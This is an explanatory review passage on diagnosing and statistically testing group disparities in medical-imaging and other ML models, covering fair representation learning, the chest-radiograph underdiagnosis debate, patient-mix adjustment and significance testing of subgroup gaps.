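Glocker and colleagues also trained one multitask network to predict disease, race and sex, with shared features and a separate prediction layer for each task. If race or sex helped to detect disease, the extra labels might improve disease detection. The AUROC for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) stayed at about 0.86 on CheXpert and 0.90 on MIMIC-CXR, a second dataset.

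This could be because race and sex are irrelevant to the task, or because the ordinary disease network already used them. The probe results support the first explanation. The multitask network predicted race with an AUROC about 0.17 higher than a probe on the ordinary disease network did, and sex with an AUROC about 0.07 higher, so the disease network encoded both much less strongly than it could have.

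Glocker and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features vary most. In the multitask network, the first direction mainly separated the sexes, the second separated disease from health, and the third and fourth mainly separated racial groups. Since these directions are at right angles, the network resembled scenario B. Along the main disease direction, only one of the comparisons between racial groups and between sexes showed a significant difference. But the final scores for pleural effusion were shifted for Black patients, and the researchers warn that their plots could miss weak links.

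The relation between the disease direction and the group direction matters more for diagnosing the disparity than the probe's accuracy does. The analyst can check this relation by comparing the groups' average scores among cases with the same label, as described earlier, though a difference in those averages may come from disease severity or another real difference between the patients.

### Removing group information

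A more forceful test is to remove group information from the features and check whether the gap closes. Several studies show why the result is hard to interpret.

In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to give positive decisions to equal shares of each group, a target called demographic parity. They used 72 pairs of target and protected attributes in CelebA, with twelve strengths of the fairness constraint for each pair, and then probed the learned features for group membership. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger constraint tended to make the group easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

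Lohaus and colleagues then built a network that explicitly adjusts scores by predicted group, as they suspected the networks trained for parity were doing implicitly. It has one prediction layer for the target and another for the group, and adds a multiple of the group prediction to the target score. If the group prediction is close to 1 for men and 0 for women, this is almost the same as giving men a different threshold. On some tasks, the combined score closely reproduced the decisions of the networks trained for parity. A gap that closes after training for parity is therefore poor evidence that the features improved, since the network may have learned to recognise the groups and shift their scores. The researchers add that this may be unlawful in American hiring, where a 1991 amendment forbids using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

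Other methods try to remove the information itself. A common one trains part of the network to predict the group and trains the features to defeat it. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that this can't help when the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Their argument has three steps:

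1. Under ideal training, a network keeps only information that helps to predict the label. Removal changes something only if group information was helpful in the training data.
2. Removal does no harm only if group information is useless for predicting the labels of the test cases.
3. Group information can't be both helpful and useless in the same distribution.

Researchers tested removing group information from the learned features in 660 training runs on radiographs, skin images and retinal images. When training and test data matched, removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it in both groups. They also biased one group's training data in three ways, by corrupting images, dropping cases or changing labels, and tested on unaltered data. Removal helped the affected group only when the images had been corrupted and the group was easy to recognise. Where groups were hard to tell apart,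 it substantially lowered accuracy for both. The features may therefore still be at fault when removal doesn't help, because it may have destroyed disease information along with group information.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* distinguishes two ways to remove group information from features. Marginal invariance gives the features the same distribution in every group. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among cases with the same label. The choice matters when groups have different base rates (shares of positive cases), because marginal invariance then forces the classifier to make positive decisions at the same rate in every group. Two groups' overall error rates must then add up to at least the difference in their base rates, which is 18 percentage points for base rates of 50% and 32%.

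The study compared both targets on five tabular datasets and two radiograph tasks, after deleting half of the positives in the group with the lower base rate. These were the results on Dutch census data:

| Training | AUROC of the group probe | Gap in positive decisions | Gap in error rates | AUROC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Marginal invariance | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
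| Class-conditional invariance | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

Removing nearly all group information turned a very small gap in error rates between groups into a large one. Marginal invariance widened the gap in four of the seven tasks and narrowed it in the other three, including both radiograph tasks. The removal was incomplete in the radiograph tasks, where a probe could still predict group with an AUROC above 0.6.

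Class-conditional invariance narrowed the gap in six tasks and lowered AUROC by at most three points. But like separate thresholds, it can close a gap regardless of its cause. It can also hide real differences, for example if one group's patients have more severe disease, and it generally conflicts with calibration within groups when base rates differ.

In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) show that removing group information from a model's features may not remove group disparities from its predictions. They studied networks that predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly, and measured the difference between two groups' average predictions. Erasing group information from the network's internal state left most of this difference, because the output also depended on the skill that the next exercise tests. Correcting the output removed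 the difference but raised the mean squared error by 0.021 on average.

They also give the minimum cost of removing such a difference from the best possible prediction:

extra mean squared error = p₀ × p₁ × Δ² / R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population, Δ is the difference in average predictions, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the internal state explains. For two equally large groups and a difference of 20 points, the loss from removal is 0.02 if the state explains half of the variation and 0.10 if it explains a tenth. For a given difference, the loss is greater when the state explains less of the variation, so a weak probe doesn't guarantee that group information can be removed with little loss.

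In tutoring, a program that predicts equal success for unequal groups overestimates how well the students who are behind will do, and may offer them less help.

### More data, another model or better measurements

A ranking part that survives all the interventions on the prediction layer still doesn't prove that the network has the wrong architecture. Chen and colleagues split each group's error rate into three terms:

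error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that remains with the best possible prediction from the available inputs. Bias is the additional error of the model's typical prediction, which is the majority vote of models trained on many different samples. Variance is the change in error when individual models depart from that vote. It can be negative for yes-or-no predictions, because a model that departs from a wrong majority vote is correct. The gap in error rate between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

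| Term that differs between groups | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A more flexible model narrows the gap on the same data | Change the model |
| Variance | The gap narrows as the training set grows | Collect more cases, especially from the worse-served group |
| Noise | The gap persists across good models and large training sets | Measure something new, or measure it better |

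Whether an error counts as noise depends on where the analysis starts. If an early layer discards a faint sign of disease, the resulting error is noise for an analyst who sees only the final features, but bias for one who starts from the image. An analyst can tell the two apart by replacing the features. Noise in the image is the same for every network, so it cancels when the analyst compares two networks on the same images, and any change in the gap between groups must come from bias or variance.

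To estimate the effect of more data, Chen and colleagues train the model on subsets of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error rate:

error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training cases, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. A difference in δ can come from bias or noise, but not from variance. Estimates of δ are uncertain because they extrapolate beyond the available data.

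Chen and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. With the full training set, it missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. The gap in missed cases shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. From the fitted curves, they predicted that even with unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain in missed cases and 8 points in the false positive rate. One estimate of noise was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so the inputs probably don't predict income equally well for both groups.

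These figures are error rates at a shared threshold of 0.5, so they don't isolate the ranking part. Women had more missed cases but a lower FPR (3.3% against 11.1%), which suggests an offset. Chen's split can count such an offset as noise. In the earlier two-score example, if the scores were the best possible predictions from the available inputs, the whole 30-point TPR gap would count as noise, even though separate thresholds could close it.

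Comparing error rates within smaller groups can show which measurements are missing. Among managers and executives, the income model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. Among people in all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. The available variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help.

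The remedy can differ from one task to another. In predicting book ratings from reviews, the mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and the results suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap entirely. In predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, more training data narrowed only some of the gaps between ethnic groups. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates despite similar death rates of 10.9% and 10.3%. Error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and Chen and colleagues suggest collecting more cases or recording more variables for these patients.

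## Chest radiographs: group differences, hospitals and patient mix

Changing the parts of a model can't show whether its groups contain comparable patients or equally reliable labels. Researchers have debated both questions at length for models that read chest radiographs, beginning with a report that such models miss disease more often in underserved patients.

### The report of underdiagnosis

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three public collections. MIMIC-CXR comes from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital in California, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also trained a network on all 707,626 images together.

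They studied the label "no finding", which means that a radiograph shows none of the listed diseases. A positive is therefore a healthy radiograph. The false positive rate is the share of diseased radiographs that the model calls healthy, or the underdiagnosis rate. The false negative rate is the share of healthy radiographs that it calls diseased, or the overdiagnosis rate.

All groups shared one threshold. In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups at once. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but that test set included few people over 80, and the hospital admits only patients whose illness it is studying.

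Chance is unlikely to explain the differences between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues later calculated that underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differed by up to 12.2 percentage points between groups defined by race and sex. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 1.7 points if every image were independent.

Groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were selectively calling underserved patients healthy, since random errors would have raised both rates. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found the same pattern in a newer kind of model. Shifting one group's scores relative to another's would also produce this pattern, so the gap could come entirely from the threshold.

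### The objection about patients and labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the study couldn't separate a biased model from biased data. They described three ways in which the groups' data may differ:

- **Population shift:** the groups differ in characteristics such as age.
- **Prevalence shift:** the groups have different base rates. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40.
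- **Annotation shift:** doctors overlook disease more often in one group, so similar images get different labels.

When groups differ only by population and prevalence shift, labels follow the same standard in every group, and developers can correct the gap by resampling, reweighting or changing thresholds. Annotation shift is harder to correct because the model learns from similar images with contradictory labels. Relabeling the images is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

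Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed out that a random split puts the same label errors into the training and test sets. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 500 diseased and 500 healthy radiographs, but the records wrongly list 100 of group B's diseased radiographs, chosen at random, as healthy. One model uses only the image and is wrong 10% of the time. Another has learned the records' errors and treats those 100 radiographs as if they were healthy.

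| | Recorded as diseased, called healthy | Recorded as healthy, called diseased | Really diseased, called healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, either model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Group B, model that judges the image | 10% | 23% | 10% |
| Group B, model that repeats the errors | 10% | 10% | 26% |

An evaluator can see only the first two columns of figures, where the sound model appears to treat the groups differently and the harmful model appears fair. Neither model shows the pattern in the original study, where underserved groups had more missed disease and fewer false alarms. Random omissions like these therefore can't explain the reported gap, but they could hide its real size.

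The labels may be unreliable. Software extracted them from the text of radiology reports, and in CheXpert its "no finding" labels reached an F1 score of only 0.76 against radiologists' labels. The F1 score combines the TPR and the positive predictive value, and its maximum is 1. In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made a related objection about confounders, factors such as age that are linked to both the group and the error rate.

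*Nature Medicine* published a reply to both comments in 2022. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already addressed several of these points in the original article. They acknowledged that their labels could contain doctors' own underdiagnosis, which they feared the models would amplify. They argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if base rates differ, because patients whose disease is missed are harmed whatever the reason. They also doubted that separate thresholds were a good remedy, because thresholds for small groups are uncertain, the number of groups multiplies with each added characteristic, and self-reported race has no clear boundaries.

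The disagreement is partly about what an evaluation is for. If the labels are right, the error rates are enough to show that the classifier misses a group's patients more often. But choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause, which the original study did not establish.

### What happened when the patients were matched

Glocker and colleagues, including all three researchers who raised the first objection, tested part of it on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They set one threshold per model and label to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. The racial groups had ROC curves of similar shape but different operating points.

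Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than patients in the other racial groups, and in both collections they more often had no finding. The researchers therefore resampled the test set with replacement so that the groups were equally large and had similar ages and base rates.

| TPR / FPR | Black patients, original | Black patients, resampled | White patients, original | White patients, resampled |
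|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 84% / 23% | 81% / 20% | 79% / 20% | 80% / 20% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 80% / 25% | 77% / 21% | 75% / 19% | 74% / 20% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 71% / 16% | 72% / 18% | 77% / 21% | 78% / 21% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 79% / 15% | 80% / 16% | 84% / 22% | 85% / 22% |

Matching removed most of the gap for "no finding". Equalising the base rates can't have done this directly, because the TPR and the FPR are each calculated from cases with only one label. The change must have come from matching the ages or from a different mix of diseases among the radiographs with a finding.

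For pleural effusion, most of the gap remained. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models detect this condition less well in Black patients. The resampled AUROC in CheXpert supports this (0.85 for Black patients against 0.87 for white patients). In MIMIC-CXR, however, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90 against 0.89), so the gap there looks more like an offset. The confidence intervals became narrower after resampling, probably too narrow, because repeatedly drawing the same 879 Black patients in CheXpert adds no information.

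The researchers then tested each model on the other hospital's images, and the shifts hardly changed. On MIMIC-CXR, the FPR for "no finding" among Black patients was 25% with either model. Glocker and colleagues took this as a sign that the composition of the test sets caused the gaps. But in both training sets, Black patients had more radiographs without findings and fewer with effusions than white patients, so both models could have learned the same offset.

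### More than a hundred models, one hospital at a time

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the pattern held for other models. They took nine public image encoders, networks that turn an image into features, and left them unchanged. They fitted a logistic regression to each encoder's features for each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia, giving 117 models. Each model had one threshold for all groups and hospitals, set so that the model detected 80% of the positive validation images.

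They measured the difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values. This difference is almost always above zero, even when the model treats the groups equally, so they redrew patients 1,000 times to estimate how large it would be by chance. They called a difference significant only if it remained so after correcting for the number of models tested. Race was available only for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The table shows medians across the 117 models.

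| | AUROC difference | Expected by chance | Models with a significant difference | FPR difference | Expected by chance | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals pooled | 0.059 | 0.035 | 40 | 0.210 | 0.030 | 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 |
| CheXpert | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 |

In MIMIC-CXR, groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed cases. The same group had the lowest false positive rate and the lowest true positive rate in 60 of the 117 models, compared with 29 expected by chance. CheXpert gives weaker evidence of this pattern, which appeared in 48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance.

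The results for MIMIC-CXR patients under 40 show how an offset could explain the pattern. Hispanic patients had a median FPR of 13% and a median TPR of 50%, while white patients had medians of 28% and 70%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variances, these rates would put positives and negatives 1.13 standard deviations apart for Hispanic patients and 1.11 for white patients, so the two operating points would lie on almost the same ROC curve. These are medians over many models, so they illustrate the pattern but don't prove it for any one model.

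The results also fit the original report of underdiagnosis, since a lower TPR for Hispanic patients means the models miss more of their disease. That gap would still be harmful if an offset explained it. However, no race difference in TPR was significant within either hospital, perhaps because far fewer radiographs show a given disease than lack it.

Comparing women with men gave similar results. The AUROC differed significantly between the sexes in 8 of 54 models in PadChest and in no models in the other four collections. Seven of those eight models detected an enlarged heart and ranked women's images more accurately than men's. The FPR differed significantly in 93 models in MIMIC-CXR and 55 in CheXpert.

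### How pooling hospitals can create a difference

Suppose that at hospital X, negatives' scores have mean 0 and positives' scores have mean 2, both with variance 1. Hospital Y uses different equipment, which raises every score by 1. Within each hospital, the AUROC is 0.92 for every group. If all of group A's patients come from hospital X and group B's come equally from both, the pooled AUROC is 0.92 for group A but 0.90 for group B. At a threshold of 1, the FPR is 16% for group A and 33% for group B.

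The racial groups in the study were unevenly spread across the datasets. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR, which was collected in Boston, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian test patients came from CheXpert, which was collected at Stanford. In the pooled data, one model for detecting a collapsed lung gave false alarms for 34% of Asian patients' radiographs and 11% of Hispanic patients'. Part of that gap could come from differences between the hospitals.

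Pooling may not explain all 40 significant AUROC differences, though. The median difference was 0.059 in the pooled data and 0.060 in the Boston patients alone (MIMIC-CXR), but the difference expected by chance rose from 0.035 to 0.046. Some of the 40 differences may therefore have lost significance only because each hospital had fewer patients.

### Whether the rankings are really equal

In the median model, the AUROC difference had to reach about 0.082 in MIMIC-CXR and about 0.065 in CheXpert to be significant, even before correcting for the number of models, so a real difference of 0.06 could easily go undetected. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, an AUROC difference of 0.066 came with a ranking part of 15 to 19 percentage points, which is more than the median race gap in FPR at either hospital.

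The true difference is probably smaller than 0.06, since chance alone would produce much of a difference that size. The median difference was almost exactly what chance would produce in CheXpert, and somewhat larger in MIMIC-CXR. The study is good evidence that racial groups had different operating points at the shared threshold, but weaker evidence that they had the same ROC curve. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant difference may still be real, and recommend that future studies test for equality within a margin fixed in advance.

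The age results show that the method can detect differences in ranking. Within hospitals, the AUROC differed significantly between age bands in 64 of the 117 models, and the FPR did so in 116.

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested 299 models built on 22 encoders they trained themselves and one untrained network with random weights. None had a significant race difference in AUROC within either hospital. Within hospitals, the median FPR difference was 0.092 for the public encoders, 0.096 for encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each racial category, and 0.093 for the random network.

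The result for the random network shows that an FPR gap of this size can arise without any learned features. It doesn't show that trained features are equally good for every group, because a network that ranks all patients poorly may rank them about equally poorly in every group. It also doesn't rule out the prediction layer as a source of the gap, because every model's layer was a logistic regression fitted to the same pool of patients, and the researchers did not refit it on balanced data.

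They also did not test whether separate thresholds would close the gaps. Their advice to examine each group's threshold before retraining is reasonable, but it is based only on the pattern of errors. They do cite a study by William Lotter that reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing separate thresholds for different radiograph views, which doesn't require knowing a patient's race.

### What a group difference means under different causes

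Pfohl and colleagues worked out what to expect from a group comparison under different assumptions about how the groups' data arise. The table covers models that don't receive group membership as an input.

| What differs between the groups | What stays the same | What happens to performance |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of features (covariate shift) | The risk for given features | It usually differs, but becomes equal when the groups' features are matched |
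| The risk for given features (outcome shift) | The mix of features | It differs, and matching the features doesn't explain the difference |
| The base rate (label shift) | How cases with the same label look | TPR, FPR and ROC curves are equal |
| How cases with the same label look (presentation shift) | The base rate | It differs, and matching the labels doesn't explain the difference |

The last two rows suit radiographs best, since disease changes the image. Different base rates alone would leave the TPR and FPR equal across groups, so prevalence shift in this strict sense can't explain the gaps that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. The objection by Bernhardt and colleagues is stronger for age, which affects both how a chest looks and how likely disease is. A model can infer from the image that a patient is young and learn that young patients are usually healthy.

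Pfohl and colleagues propose weighting the population to resemble one group in a chosen respect, then comparing its performance with that group's. A simpler version compares two groups directly. Suppose a model misses disease at these rates:

| | Missed, under 40 | Missed, 40 and over | Share of diseased patients under 40 | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
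| Group B | 34% | 19% | 60% | 28% |

If 60% of group A's diseased patients were under 40, the model would miss 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 15% = 24% of them. Age therefore accounts for 6 points of the 10-point gap, and 4 points remain.

A model can be poor even if the gap disappears after weighting, because under covariate shift even a very poor model performs equally across groups with matched features. In the example, missing 30% of disease in younger patients might be unavoidable, or the training data might have included too few young patients. Replacing the features or adding training data, as described in the previous section, can help distinguish these explanations.

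Weighting also can't correct every problem with how patients were selected. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible model for each group remains valid for the wider population if selection depended only on the features or the group, but may not if it also depended on the outcome. This is a concern for MIMIC-CXR, where Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had no race or insurance data for about 100,000 radiographs of patients seen only in the emergency department. If doctors admit patients with mild disease more readily from one group than from another, data from admitted patients will give a misleading comparison of the groups.

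### Splitting a gap by patients and outcomes

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, divide a difference in performance between two populations into three terms. They start with the model's error rate in one population and replace its data with the other's, one part at a time:

1. Replace the baseline characteristics, such as age and sex. The change in the error rate is the baseline term.
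2. Replace the other features, such as diagnoses, among people with the same baseline characteristics. The further change is the feature term.
3. Replace the outcomes among people with the same characteristics and features. The remaining change is the outcome term.

The three terms sum to the whole difference. In the age example above, the baseline term would be 6 points, and the other two would add up to the remaining 4. The method then estimates how much each variable contributes to the feature and outcome terms, with confidence intervals. It doesn't require a diagram of which variables cause which.

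Feng and colleagues applied the decomposition to a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The model's accuracy was 70% for general patients but 53% for patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the patients, not in their outcomes. The decomposition pointed to two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and the other to mental health or substance use disorders in remission. Doctors at the hospital found this explanation plausible, since more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. A simple comparison of averages, by contrast, found significant differences in nearly every variable.

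Outcomes mattered more in the other example, a model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance. It was 84% accurate in Nebraska but only 66% accurate in Louisiana. People with similar characteristics had different chances of having public insurance in the two states, and income contributed most to this difference. Reweighting the Nebraska data would not correct this, but data from Louisiana could help the model learn how those characteristics relate to coverage there.

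Unlike the ROC split, this split can mix threshold and ranking effects in any of its three terms, because accuracy depends on both. Both examples used tables of named variables. For radiographs, an analyst would have to supply variables such as age, view and hospital, because individual pixels would not give a useful explanation. The method also needs the two populations to overlap. If every patient in one group comes from a hospital that treated nobody from the other, the data can't separate the effect of the group from that of the hospital.

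### A procedure for checking the patient mix

1. **Find out how the cases entered the data.** Record which hospitals supplied them, whom those hospitals admit, and whose race, age or other group information is missing. Compare the patients with missing information with the rest.

2. **Report each hospital separately.** If a gap appears only in the pooled data, compare its size as well as its significance with the gaps within hospitals. Losing significance may only reflect the smaller samples.

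3. **Compare similar patients.** Divide each hospital's cases by age and by the direction of the X-ray beam, which often differs between patients who can stand and those in bed. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, insurance groups differed significantly in FPR within hospitals in 116 of 117 models. But 81% of the radiographs from patients with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, came from patients aged 60 or over, compared with 28% for Medicaid. Within age bands, only 18 models still had a significant difference. The median difference fell from 0.089 to 0.063, while the difference expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054, so age probably explains most of the insurance gap.

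4. **Stop dividing when the groups become too small.** When Lotfinia and colleagues divided patients by hospital, view and age together, the race difference in FPR was still significant in 88 models. But an AUROC difference now had to reach about 0.143 to be significant, which is too large for the test to say much about ranking. Weighting or resampling can match several characteristics at once, but it relies heavily on a few patients if the groups barely overlap.

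5. **Check the labels in every group.** Ask experts to label a random sample of images from each group again, without seeing the original label or the patient's group. Include images recorded as healthy, since disease that doctors overlooked will be among them. Where possible, compare the labels with a later diagnosis or a more accurate scan.

6. **Split the remaining gap.** Draw the groups' ROC curves again for the matched patients and calculate the threshold and ranking parts. Report these alongside the original gap, because matching the patients on paper doesn't change how many people the model misses in practice.

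Matching on a characteristic can also hide part of the disparity. A group with poorer access to care may reach hospital later, with more severe disease. Matching on severity then shows whether the model treats similar images alike, but removes this effect of unequal care from the comparison. An analyst should therefore give a reason for matching on each characteristic, and report the gap with and without that matching.

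## How much of a gap is test-sample noise

Even after an analyst matches the patients and splits the gap, the result is an estimate from a limited number of people, so part of it may be due to chance.

### Why the largest gap is above zero when all groups are equal

Suppose a model has a true FPR of 20% in every group. By chance, the measured rate will be slightly too high in some groups and too low in others. Many audits report the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. This difference can't be negative, so chance pushes it above the true gap of zero. The gap tends to grow as the number of groups increases, because extreme values become more likely, and as the groups get smaller, because their rates are noisier. The table shows the same 2,000 negatives divided into more and more groups of equal size.

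| Groups | Negatives per group | Average gap between highest and lowest FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 4 | 500 | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 200 | 8.7 points |
| 20 | 100 | 14.9 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated six common measures of disparity between groups, and all six overstated the true disparity. An auditor could conclude that a model treats language groups less equally than age groups just because the data contain 40 languages but only 15 age bands. Leaving out small groups reduces the overstatement, but it also excludes people who may already be marginalised.

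Lum and colleagues instead correct one of the six measures, the variance of the groups' values:

corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average squared standard error of the groups' values

If 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%, the variance of their observed accuracies averages 0.0032, a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The average squared standard error is also 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so subtracting it leaves a corrected variance of about zero. If the result is negative, it is set to zero.

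A confidence interval needs a further correction. Intervals are usually computed with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test set with replacement and recalculates the measure each time. The test set already contains sampling noise, and each new draw adds about as much again. For a rate Y* based on n people in a bootstrap sample, Lum and colleagues therefore subtract Y*(1 − Y*)(2/n − 1/n²), nearly twice the usual correction. They simulated 100 groups 1,000 times. When the groups were truly equal, the 95% intervals with no correction or a single correction never contained the true variance, while those with the double correction contained it more than 99% of the time. When the groups differed, the double-corrected intervals contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

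The correction changed the conclusion for a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals suggested clear variation in TPR across racial groups and across age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both. An auditor still needs each group's rate, because the variance doesn't show which group is worse off.

### A test for the largest gap

Lotfinia and colleagues test the gap between the highest and lowest group directly. Their procedure, here for the FPR, works for any measure.

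1. Draw people from the test set with replacement until the new sample has as many people as the original. Include all of a person's records each time that person comes up.
2. Calculate each group's FPR in the new sample and subtract the group's FPR in the full test set. This recentring removes any real difference between the groups and leaves only the noise.
3. Subtract the lowest recentred value from the highest.
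4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The results show which gaps chance alone would produce, and their mean is the gap expected by chance.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of chance gaps at least as large as the observed gap) / (1 + number of samples).
6. Correct for the number of tests.
7. Report the critical value, which is the mean of the chance gaps plus 1.645 times their standard deviation. An observed gap has to exceed roughly this value to reach p < 0.05 before the correction in step 6.

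Suppose three groups have FPRs of 28%, 20% and 17%, so the observed gap is 11 points. In one new sample the rates are 30%, 19% and 17.5%. Subtracting each group's original rate gives recentred values of +2, −1 and +0.5 points, so the chance gap is 3 points, the distance from −1 to +2.

The critical value is the smallest observed gap that counts as significant. If the true gap is that size, the test will miss it in roughly half of all samples because the observed gap will fall below the critical value. For a simple difference between two groups, an observed gap of about 2 standard errors is significant, but the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

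For step 6, Lotfinia and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It sorts the p-values of all m tests, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/m, and marks the k tests with the smallest p-values as significant. On average, at most 5% of the tests it marks as significant are false alarms. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use the stricter Holm–Bonferroni method in *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing subgroups. This method limits the chance of even one false alarm. They also warn against choosing which subgroups to test after seeing the results.

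Shuffling the group labels is a common alternative to recentring. But plain shuffling assumes the groups are alike in every respect, including base rates, so it can give misleading p-values when only the FPRs are equal. Sutariya and Petersen reduce this problem by dividing each gap by its standard error before comparing it with the shuffled gaps.

Resampling also fails in very small groups. If a group has 15 negatives and no false positives, its FPR is zero in every resample, so the estimate wrongly appears certain. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) switch to a Bayesian estimate when any relevant count is below 30. They also calculate when a group is too small for any test. For example, if a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, for a test to detect that the model rejects the group more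 often.

### Counting people instead of records

Lotfinia and colleagues checked their significance test by shuffling the recorded races among the test patients 100 times, keeping each patient's images together. Any difference between the shuffled groups was due to chance, so a sound test should give p < 0.05 about 5% of the time. They compared their test with one that treats every image as independent, across two encoders and 13 findings.

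| Measure | p < 0.05 when counting images | p < 0.05 when resampling patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 13.3% | 6.2% |
| TPR | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| FPR | 52.0% | 5.2% |

When images were treated as independent, about half of the FPR tests were significant even though race had no connection with the scores. In MIMIC-CXR, 11,179 test patients supplied 44,636 images, and a model that raises a false alarm on one image of a patient will often do so on another. If each patient has m images whose errors have a correlation of r, the variance of a rate is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the images were independent. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large and the standard error 1.6 times as large.

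In the real comparisons by race, sex, age and insurance, 1,036 of 1,404 gaps were significant when counting images and 911 when resampling patients.

An audit should state how many people with the relevant label each rate is based on. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes a comparison of true positive rates (TPRs) by race that uses 43 hospital stays from 38 patients in one group and 31 stays from 24 patients in the other. Even if all the stays were independent, a 95% interval on the gap would extend about 23 percentage points in each direction for TPRs near 50%. Of the 60 pass-or-fail verdicts in that audit, 17 had a 95% interval that contained the limit of 0.05, so the sample could not establish whether those comparisons passed or failed.

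### Why a significant FPR gap and a non-significant AUROC gap prove little

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested whether their method detects a real loss of ranking accuracy. They shuffled the race labels again and added random noise to the smallest group's scores. The AUROC test gave p < 0.05 9% of the time without noise, only 25% of the time with noise of half a standard deviation of the scores, and 64% of the time with noise of a full standard deviation.

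In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, noise of half a standard deviation would lower group A's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88 if half of the cases are positive. At an FPR of 16%, the TPR would fall by 10 points, and the entire fall would be a ranking loss.

The tests differ in power partly because they depend on different cases. Consider two groups, each with 50 positives and 1,000 negatives from different people, an AUROC of 0.80, and an FPR of 20% at the shared threshold. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variances, the TPR is about 64%. A difference between the groups has to reach roughly these values to be significant at the 5% level:

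| Measure | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| FPR | 3.5 points |
| TPR | 19 points |
| AUROC | 0.11 |

A small offset would be significant in FPR, while the AUROC test could miss a ranking part of nearly 19 points in TPR. But with noise of one standard deviation, the FPR test detected the change only 33% of the time, about half as often as the AUROC test, because noise harms the ranking more than it moves the FPR. The power of each test depends on the type of change as well as the number of cases.

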